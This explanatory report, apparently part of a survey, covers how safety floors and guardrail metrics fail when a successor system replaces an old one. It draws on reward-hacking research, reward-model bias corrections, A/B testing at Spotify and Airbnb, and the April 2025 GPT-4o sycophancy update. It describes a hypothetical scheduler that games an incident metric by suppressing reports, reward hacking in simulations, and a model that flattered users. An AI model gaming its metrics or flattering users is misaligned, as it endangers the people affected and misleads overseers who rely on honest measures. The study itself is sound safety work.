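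Combining several metrics works when their errors differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models reduces reward hacking, and that the result approaches what the ideal reward would give at a rate of one over the square root of the number of models. Halving the remaining gap therefore takes roughly four times as many models. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, and systematic bias is left to future work. Discouraged reporting is a systematic bias because it always makes the hospital look safer.

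Giving each metric its own floor can help even when every metric is biased. It works when distorting all the metrics together costs more than providing real safety. Suppose the hospital adds a floor based on blood tests and prescriptions, which show some injuries whether or not anyone reports them. The old software scores 4 on this metric, all from real safety, and distorting the metric costs 2.5 per unit. Faking a unit of safety on both metrics then costs 3.5, while a unit of real safety costs 3, so the successor keeps its costs lowest by keeping all 4 units of real safety. If distorting the second metric cost only 1.5 per unit, faking both would cost less than real safety, which would again fall to zero.

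The most direct check is to audit safety itself. Reviewers could read a random sample of patient records in full, or watch what happens on the wards. Comparing the incidents they find with those staff reported would also show how many go unreported. If staff reported 80 percent of the incidents found under the old software but only 20 percent under its successor, a count of 100 reports would mean about 125 incidents under the old software and about 500 under the successor.

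Audits need large samples when harm is rare. If avoidable harm doubles from 2 to 4 percent of patients, a sample of 100 records will contain about four cases instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 2,000 will contain about 80 instead of 40. The auditors also have to choose the sample themselves and use evidence that the successor doesn't control, because reading more patient notes may not reveal much if the successor writes them.

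An audit might deter the successor only if the result affects something in its objective. If auditors have a 10 percent chance of discovering the missing safety, the penalty would have to be at least 80 units to cancel the 8 units that the successor saves. An audit that doesn't deter the successor can still protect patients if the hospital is ready to bring back the old software when auditors find a problem.

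### Limiting how far the successor can depart from known behaviour

Another approach is to limit the optimisation that makes a metric diverge from its goal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds conditions under which optimising a proxy harder always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single threshold and then hurts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that even a crude proxy can bring some improvement if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

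A quantilizer limits how often it can choose any action, relative to how common that action was before. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the schedules that hospital managers have made in the past, and ranks them by its objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction, q, in proportion to how common each action was. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that it can never choose an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If one past schedule in 1,000 depended on suppressed reports, a quantilizer using the top 10 percent would choose such a schedule at most 1 time in 100.

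This also limits the expected harm. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's original work on the idea, reports her proof that using the top 10 percent causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as acting on the base distribution. Carey shows that such a guarantee requires a limit on how far the explicit score can underestimate real performance. Discouraged reporting meets that condition because it only ever inflates the score.

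The protection is weak if the bad behaviour was already common. If one past schedule in five relied on suppressed reports, the limit for the top 10 percent would be 200 percent, which rules nothing out. Wahi makes a similar point about distance limits in general, which is that a system can exploit some errors in a metric without moving far from its starting behaviour. In the reporting example, the old software already relied on 1 unit of discouragement.

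Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer makes a fresh choice each day, a harmful two-day pattern can become up to 100 times as likely as before, and this limit grows tenfold with each extra day. A hospital would do better to quantilize over whole monthly rotas, though it has fewer past examples of monthly rotas than of daily ones.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, in which a car had to climb a hill, a one-legged robot had to hop, and a player had to score at pinball without trapping the ball. An ordinary reinforcement learner gamed the stated objective in all three, and the quantilizers had better true performance. But imitating the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing on two of the tasks, including pinball, the only one where quantilizing had a theoretical guarantee.

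Developers who train language models with human feedback usually use a softer limit. They subtract a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's behaviour differs from that of the model they started with. If P(x) is the new probability of an output and Q(x) the old one, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose one in a million of the original model's outputs gets 10,000 points by mistake. A new model that produces such an output once in 1,000 times gains about 10 points on average, with a divergence from the original of about 0.006. If one output in a billion gets a million points, producing it once in 100,000 times gives the same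 gain with a divergence of only about 0.00008. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore get an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues find that weakening the penalty lets real quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, and if real quality has no upper bound.

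Their results on thresholds apply more directly to floors. They consider an agent that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold. If errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with real quality, raising the threshold far enough brings average quality back to its level with no threshold, because the actions that pass do so through huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse case, in which errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's and higher scores go with lower real value among the top scorers.

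Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores seemed light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. They also note that a bounded reward avoids catastrophic Goodhart. A hospital's incident count is bounded because it can't go below zero, yet the successor in the reporting example still removes all real safety with a modest, bounded error. Its errors also aren't independent of safety, because it deliberately replaces safety with error.

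*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to a failed floor. Under its definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, a designer uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. This works with ordinary drivers, but self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block a motorway's on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway speeds up, while the drivers on the ramp wait indefinitely.

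Their main theorem limits how much true reward can fall. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much more often the new policy reaches particular situations and takes particular actions than the old one. A successor that only just meets a floor has a proxy gain of zero, so its true loss is at most √((1 − r²)χ²)/r. If r is 0.8, the loss is at most 0.375 standard deviations when χ² is 0.25, but 1.5 when χ² is 4. A floor combined with a tight limit on χ² therefore gives some protection, even with an imperfect metric.

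The guarantee does not hold if the successor does anything the predecessor never did. The hospital also has to know r, which it can estimate only by auditing real safety under the old software.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared limits in simulators, where they could see the true reward. Higher numbers are better, and each limit is set to the strength that worked best.

| Simulated task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
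|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic controls | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

Without a limit, optimising the proxy was disastrous on all three tasks. Limiting single actions prevented the disaster but brought almost no improvement on two of them. The insulin task shows why, since a policy can give only slightly less insulin than usual at each moment and still leave patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range over time.

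Later work has extended this approach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that optimising the corrected proxy does no worse than the reference policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Their tighter limit cuts the possible loss from 0.375 to 0.3 standard deviations in the same example, for a successor that only just meets a floor. In their experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The new method still depends on choosing a realistic value for r.

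All these limits conflict with the reason for replacing the old software, which is that the successor can find schedules nobody has tried. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weaker optimisation will make a system safe enough to justify the lost performance, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. The paper is more positive about limiting how far ahead a system plans, because training that ignores outcomes after a set time doesn't reward elaborate schemes whose benefits come later.

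The hospital could also restrict only the behaviour that directly affects the metric. The successor could rearrange operations freely but not change the incident forms, choose who receives them or use the time set aside for filling them in. This would constrain the successor much less than keeping every schedule close to the old ones. Nurses might still fail to report errors for other reasons, for example because the new rota leaves them too tired to notice.

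## Experiments on correcting one bias in a model and what happens to the others

The most direct experiments on whether fixing one problem makes another worse involve reward models, which developers use to predict human ratings when training language models. Developers who find a bias in a reward model often correct only that one. The corrected bias is like a dimension with a safety floor, and the other biases are like dimensions without one.

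A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked which answer is better. If r is the score it gives an answer, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63 percent of pairs in open datasets. A reward model that used only length could match the upper figure by scoring the longer answer about half a point higher. The same earlier work found that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

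### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer corrects such a bias. Its title refers to a correction that makes a reward depend less on one bias but pushes training towards other biases correlated with it.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, against a leading open reward model. They subtracted a penalty for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

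corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

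Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have thought the training had fully succeeded. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, which means the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not sure", and that reward models already favour confident answers. This explanation fits the rise in confidence, but that rise is small compared with the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out what is right. The experiment therefore shows that harm occurred outside the targeted bias more clearly than it shows why.

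A correlation between two biases doesn't guarantee that correcting one will worsen the other. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a conflict in which other readers thought they were at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. This suggests that a length penalty might increase sycophancy, but in the training experiment the penalty had no statistically significant effect on it.

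### Why a check on existing answers can miss the damage

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether it changes true quality and whether it changes any bias other than the target. They assess both by comparing a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward.

| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
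| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a separate category for corrections whose place in this table depends on which set of answers the developer used to design them.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of existing answers, but a model trained on the corrected reward then produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the fixed set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the checker knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

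Their proof uses an example in which answers have three features, length, confidence and quality, which the reward counts equally. The correction removes length from the reward. In the answers used for the check, the three features are unrelated, so the check gives the same result whichever language model the developer plans to train. But the effect of training depends on how the features are correlated in that model's own answers. The correction raises quality by 0.5 in the units of the example if length and quality have a correlation of −0.5, meaning that the model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers quality by 0.5 if the correlation is 0.5.

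The definition of substitution is broader than the word suggests, because it counts any change in another bias, including an improvement. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, confidence falls. The proof doesn't depend on that direction, since reversing one correlation would make confidence rise without affecting the change in quality. But anyone using the categories should check which way the other bias moved.

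A correction can also change the size of the scores without changing their order. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty for departing from the starting model. A test that checks only which of two answers scores higher cannot detect this change.

Checks on existing answers can still be useful despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark predicted later results fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when researchers used it to train a language model. The proof also assumes that the checked answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, and the KL penalty is known, a developer can estimate what training will do, though the estimate is unreliable if training leads to answers the starting model rarely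 gave.

The remedy is to train the model, or at least use the corrected reward to choose among its answers, and then measure quality and the other biases in the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify a correction, which follows almost directly from how they define the categories. In practice, the developer needs a good measure of quality and a list of biases to watch. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with at least two different starting models. Even a good result rules out substitution only among the biases on the list.

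### Published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues applied this kind of test to two published corrections for length bias, using five reward models to pick the best of several answers. One, a calibration method that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025, estimates how much of each reward score is associated with length and subtracts it. On a set of general requests, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

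That figure pools answers to different requests, but a reward model is used to choose between answers to the same request. Within single requests, the four newer reward models came to favour shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. On school maths problems, all five came to favour longer answers. The quality of the chosen answers to general requests fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on maths fell by 3.6 points in one case. Two of these losses exceeded the margin of error.

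The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), did better. It averages a reward model's internal activity over long answers and over short ones, treats the difference as the direction that represents length, and removes that component before the model computes its score. In the paper's own tests on answers to the same request, the average correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models. On maths, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. These are real gains on answers the reward model selected, but two of the same researchers led both papers, so an independent comparison of the two corrections would be more convincing.

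Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, including the two corrections that Lamparth and colleagues had retested. Another twelve reported better quality after optimisation but did not measure enough of the other biases to rule out a contaminated success. The remaining thirteen did not measure quality after optimisation. None of the 30 had enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it, but missing measurements are not evidence of harm, and many of these corrections may have worked.

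### Corrections that went too far

A correction can also damage quality by overshooting its target. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of answers to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. The right answer was either left at its original length, about 171 words on average, or padded to about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the right answer equally often at both lengths.

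An older reward model did no better than chance when answers were their original length, but usually preferred the right answer once that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a concise wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can reverse the bias. They compared different reward models rather than one model before and after the data selection, so other differences between the models may have contributed to the reversal.

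The direction of the bias also depends on the answers used to measure it. One of the newer models penalised padding in maths, yet on a broader benchmark its scores rose with answer length (correlation 0.267). Longer answers on that benchmark may have been better. A developer who looked only at the benchmark might further correct a model that was already overcorrected.

The right strength varies between models too. Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' preference for answers that end with a statement of high confidence. In one model, the full correction raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386. In another, it cut the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129 because it removed useful information along with the bias. Half the correction left the second model's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a range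 of strengths whenever quality fails to improve. If a weaker correction raises quality, the original was too strong, and if no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something that mattered.

Some biases are so entangled with useful behaviour that this type of correction doesn't work at any strength. The five reward models sided with the user in 24 to 63 percent of cases where the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other losses.

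### Image classifiers with two shortcuts

An earlier experiment in which researchers controlled every bias shows the same problem in image classifiers. A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training images. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made composite pictures of city cars and country cars, each with a background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95 percent of the time.

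Li and colleagues then tried four methods of removing shortcuts. These methods need labels for the background or object in each picture. The table gives results for the method that did best when both cues were misleading, and for Li and colleagues' own approach, which corrects both shortcuts together. Negative numbers show how many percentage points of accuracy are lost when a cue points to the wrong answer.

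| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background labels only | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object labels only | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Both sets of labels | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Li and colleagues' joint method | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With all four methods, correcting one shortcut made the classifier rely more on the other. Yet each partial correction improved accuracy on pictures where both cues were misleading. The shift to the uncorrected shortcut was therefore harmful in some cases, but it did not cancel the benefit of the correction.

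These shifts also occurred with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Classifiers had learned to associate a watermark with cardboard boxes because many training pictures of boxes had one. Changing the textures of training images to make classifiers rely less on texture made them rely more on the watermark. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered pictures kept the watermark or made it stand out more.

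### Correcting several biases together

The best evidence that the tradeoff is avoidable is Li and colleagues' method for correcting several shortcuts together. It makes altered copies of the training pictures, one kind for each known shortcut, and trains a separate final layer of the classifier on each kind. Another component estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and gives more weight to the corresponding layer. On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on watermarks, texture and background, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 76.39 to 76.25 percent. It doesn't need a label for every picture, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist.

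Fein and colleagues also combined corrections for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. This loss was well within the non-inferiority margin of 5 points they had set, although that margin was generous, roughly equal to the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. An average can also hide larger losses on particular kinds of question.

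Wang and colleagues' method, called patterning, changes how much weight each training pair gets. It estimates how extra weight on a pair would affect the reward model's errors on chosen test questions, then works out the weights that should change those errors as desired. They applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters and tested the result on RM-Bench, which has easy, normal and hard questions. The right answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one in the easy questions, matches it in style in the normal ones, and is shorter or less formatted in the hard ones.

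| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted with 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted with 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The loss on easy questions was deliberate, because a model that stops relying on style loses an advantage there. But the version with three targets also did much worse on safety-related prompts that an AI should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to a small group of training pairs and confirmed the cause by experiment. They then set separate targets for each subject and difficulty level, 15 in all.

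Using the 15 targets improved the overall result on RM-Bench, the benchmark they came from. On RewardBench 2, which supplied none of the targets, the loss grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. Two versions are too few to establish a pattern, but closer control of the listed dimensions and a larger loss elsewhere are what we would expect from a partial floor. These scores also come from fixed benchmarks, so they can't show how a language model trained on the reweighted reward would behave.

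In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to remove biases without first listing them. They assume that people's ratings depend on hidden factors, some genuine and some spurious. If different people rely on different factors, a reward model can keep only those that everyone shares. They prove that this recovers the genuine factors when, among other conditions, every rater uses all of them and no spurious factor influences every rater. The last condition is demanding, because if everyone is somewhat impressed by length, the method will treat length as genuine.

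Ng and colleagues' experiments use another version of the method, in which the developer names the bias and the method keeps only factors that are statistically independent of that bias. If thorough answers tend to be longer, removing everything related to length would also remove thoroughness. The method's guarantee against bias therefore doesn't ensure that it keeps all the useful information.

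### From a corrected model to a successor

Each of these studies changed one part of a model's training and kept nearly everything else the same, so a loss could be traced to a correction. None replaced one decision-maker with another, as a hospital does when it replaces its scheduling software. In that case, the objective, capabilities and data may all change at once. If staff rest then falls, comparing the new system with the old one won't show whether the safety floor caused the loss or the successor would have cut rest anyway. To find out, the vendor would have to prepare the successor both with and without the floor and compare the resulting schedules.

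The corrections also pushed the model further than a floor would, because a length penalty keeps rewarding shorter answers however short they already are. A floor's side effects could therefore be smaller. Nobody in these experiments had to approve a loss, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether a board would have noticed one.

The same correction can help one model and harm another, and this is probably the finding that carries over best. A hospital group therefore shouldn't assume that floors that worked with one vendor's scheduler will work with the next. It would need to test each system on the schedules it produces, and measure staff rest as well as safety and access.

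## Guardrail metrics in product experiments and AI model releases

Before technology companies replace a product with a new version, they often compare the two on real users, usually in an A/B test. The company randomly divides a sample of users into two groups, gives one the new version and the other the old one, and compares the groups on several metrics. Because the groups are random, a difference too big to be luck probably comes from the change.

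Some of these metrics are guardrails, which a change must not worsen by more than a set amount. A guardrail is therefore a floor with a non-inferiority margin. Companies have used guardrails often enough to learn the drawbacks of such floors and what they fail to detect.

### Spotify's rule for releasing a change

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how Spotify turns A/B test results into a recommendation. In their example, a team wants people to play more music. Let δ be a metric's average with the new version minus its average with the old one, where the metric is scored so that higher is better, and let m be the margin.

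| Type of metric | Example | Starting assumption | Needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | No improvement (δ ≤ 0) | The data overturn it for at least one metric |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | A loss at least as big as the margin (δ ≤ −m) | The data overturn it for every guardrail |
| Deterioration | Share of users whose app crashes | No loss (δ ≥ 0) | The data overturn it for no metric |
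| Quality | Whether the two groups are the intended sizes | The experiment is sound | The data overturn it for no test |

Statisticians call the starting assumption the null hypothesis. A test rejects it only if the data would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true. Spotify also runs the deterioration test on every success and guardrail metric.

This example includes a guardrail on podcast listening because people might play more music by listening to fewer podcasts. Listening time is limited, like nurse hours in the hospital.

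To pass a guardrail test, a team has to show that any loss is smaller than the margin, so an experiment with too few users usually fails. A change passes a deterioration test unless a loss is detected, which means that an experiment with too few users usually passes. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a loss is no evidence that there isn't one. They use this weaker test for some metrics because it doesn't require choosing a margin. A hospital would want guardrails for patient safety and fair access, but it could easily add a deterioration test for staff rest.

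A guardrail also needs a margin above zero. With no margin, a change that makes no difference would pass a test at the usual 5 percent level only 5 percent of the time, no matter how many users took part. If a hospital demands proof that its new scheduling system is no worse than the old one, it must either tolerate some loss or accept only systems that are clearly better.

### Why more guardrails need more users

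With this rule, a company can mistakenly release a change that should have failed (a false positive) or hold back a good one (a false negative). The power of a test is the probability that a good change passes.

Success metrics need a correction for false positives because each one gives a useless change another chance to look like an improvement. With five independent metrics, each tested at a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Testing each metric at 1 percent keeps the overall rate below 5 percent.

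Guardrails need no correction for multiple testing, because a change has to pass all of them. Suppose a change worsens one of five guardrail metrics by its full margin. It passes that metric's test 5 percent of the time, and having to pass the other four cannot raise its chance of release.

The same requirement makes it hard for good changes to pass. If a harmless change has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, its chance of passing them all is

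0.8⁵ = 0.33

If ten independent guardrail tests each have 80 percent power, a change that harms none of the metrics has only an 11 percent chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable false-negative rate, β, by the number of guardrails, G. To keep the overall rate at 20 percent with five guardrails, each test needs a false-negative rate of 4 percent, or 96 percent power. If the change must also improve a success metric, the divisor is G + 1 and each test needs 96.7 percent power.

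They checked this in a simulation with five success metrics, five guardrails, and deterioration and quality tests. When the metrics were independent, the rule released a truly good change 25.5 percent of the time without corrections and 85.9 percent of the time with them. When the metrics nearly always moved together, the corrected design released it 95.2 percent of the time, so the experiment was larger than necessary.

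More power requires more users. For a guardrail test on a change that makes no difference, the standard formula for the number of users in each group is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Here σ measures how much the metric varies between users, m is the margin, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the false-positive rate and the power. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Number of guardrails | Power needed on each for 80% overall | Users needed, compared with one guardrail |
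|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 |
| 5 | 96% | 1.86 times |
| 10 | 98% | 2.21 times |
| 20 | 99% | 2.55 times |

Each added guardrail therefore makes the experiment larger, but by less as the list grows. Going from one guardrail to five nearly doubles the experiment's size, while going from ten to twenty adds only 15 percent.

The choice of metric and margin can matter far more. Suppose 2 percent of the hospital's patients suffer avoidable harm, and the hospital wants to rule out a rise of 0.2 percentage points. With safety as the only guardrail, it needs about 60,600 patients under each system. If it treats 40,000 patients a year and assigns half to each system, the test will take three years, or more than five and a half years with five guardrails. Widening the margin to a full percentage point cuts the requirement to about 2,400 patients per system, but the new system could then count as "no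 worse" even if it raised avoidable harm by nearly half.

Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to make some metrics guardrails because testing them would require too many users. This is one reason why floors stay partial, and it affects which floors are missing. Rare and variable outcomes require the most users to test, and rare outcomes include some of the worst harms. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that if decision-makers still look at the excluded metrics informally, leaving them out of the test only means managing the risk badly.

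Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a plainer account of the same work, acknowledges that the rule won't suit some decisions, such as those that depend on factors outside the experiment. Somebody then has to decide, and Airbnb's system includes this step.

### How Airbnb combines guardrails with approval

Airbnb has many teams with different goals, so one can improve its own metric at another's expense. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* gives an example in which hiding a host's house rules at checkout increased bookings but lowered review ratings.

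InfoQ's *Airbnb* describes three guardrails for catching such cases. The impact guardrail flags a change if a metric appears to fall by more than a threshold, t. The power guardrail flags an experiment whose results are too imprecise, for example if the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is 0.8t or more. The third guardrail flags any statistically significant fall, however small, and is useful for sensitive metrics such as revenue.

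When the system flags a change, the affected teams and other stakeholders investigate it further and decide whether to stop it. As reported in 2021, the system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stopped about five of them.

Many of the flags could have been false alarms, so approving four out of five flagged changes was not necessarily lax. At a standard error of 0.8t, a metric that hasn't changed will appear to fall by more than t about 11 percent of the time. With five such metrics, 43 percent of harmless changes would raise a flag if their errors were independent. An experiment can also fail the power guardrail without any sign of harm. But the figures don't include how many of the 20 approved changes did damage later, so they don't establish that the reviewers chose well.

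With escalation, a false alarm leads to a meeting rather than the loss of a good product change, so Airbnb can set its thresholds fairly tight. But reviewers can waive any guardrail, and the hybrid standard forbids such waivers for protected dimensions.

For the hospital, automatic review by the board would protect staff rest well but would be too weak for patient safety. Safety and access could keep floors that nobody can waive, while a fall in rest beyond some threshold would automatically send the schedule to the board. The board would then learn about lost rest from a measurement and wouldn't have to rely on the successor's summary. It could still approve the loss, but would be less likely to do so by accident.

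### What a product experiment can miss

Some harms take longer to appear than the experiment lasts. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes near-real-time results that cover only an experiment's first 24 hours, after which teams can use more comprehensive ones. A day is long enough to catch a major fault, but nurses might put up with shorter breaks for a month and resign after six months. To detect that effect, the hospital would have to keep some wards on the old schedule for at least six months.

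An average can hide losses to a small group here, as it could with the night nurses. The hospital could test a small group of patients separately, but if the group is a twentieth of the total, the whole experiment would need about twenty times as many patients to measure the effect on that group as precisely as the effect on all patients.

Low power is a particular problem for deterioration tests. If the true loss is the same size as the standard error, a test at the 5 percent level detects it only about 26 percent of the time. Airbnb's power guardrail sensibly addresses this by treating an imprecise result as a reason for review.

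A margin can be too wide even when the statistics are sound. Schultzberg and colleagues say experimenters often struggle to choose one, and a team in a hurry has a reason to choose a wide one. Spotify's deterioration test gives some protection. If the margin is 2 percent and a large experiment shows a clear loss of 1 percent, the change passes the guardrail but fails the deterioration test. In a small experiment, the same loss may not be clear enough to fail the test. Airbnb raises its threshold for experiments that reach fewer users so that they can finish in a similar time, which lets larger losses through. A company that replaces its product often could lose up to the margin with each replacement.

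Larger samples and tighter margins don't protect an outcome that no metric measures. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025 when it updated one of the models in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

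The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A developer has to test a proposal as a whole as well as in parts. Microsoft tells its experimenters to break a complex change into simple ones and measure each, which would expose a harmful part of an otherwise good change. But in OpenAI's case, the parts looked fine and the harm seems to have come from combining them.

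OpenAI checked new models in several ways. Automated evaluations covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff spent time with each new model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, in which a model makes things up, but used these results more to track progress than to block a launch. It ran further tests on models that might be at the frontier of AI capability, looking for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A small number of users also tried the new model in an A/B test, and OpenAI recorded their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the model.

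None of the checks OpenAI required for release tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Others were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

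OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease about the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

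This is a clear case of a successor that passed its checks but was worse than its predecessor on sycophancy, which had no floor. It isn't evidence that the floors caused this harm. OpenAI's explanation concerns a reward for user approval, and nothing in it suggests that the safety evaluations made the model more sycophantic. That explanation may be incomplete, since it is the company's own and came within a week of the rollback.

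Spotify's rule would probably have recommended releasing the model too. If user ratings were the success metric and no guardrail covered sycophancy, the behaviour that did the damage would have counted as an improvement. Adding users to the A/B test would only have made the ratings more precise. The testers had noticed something the metrics didn't measure, but OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give their impressions.

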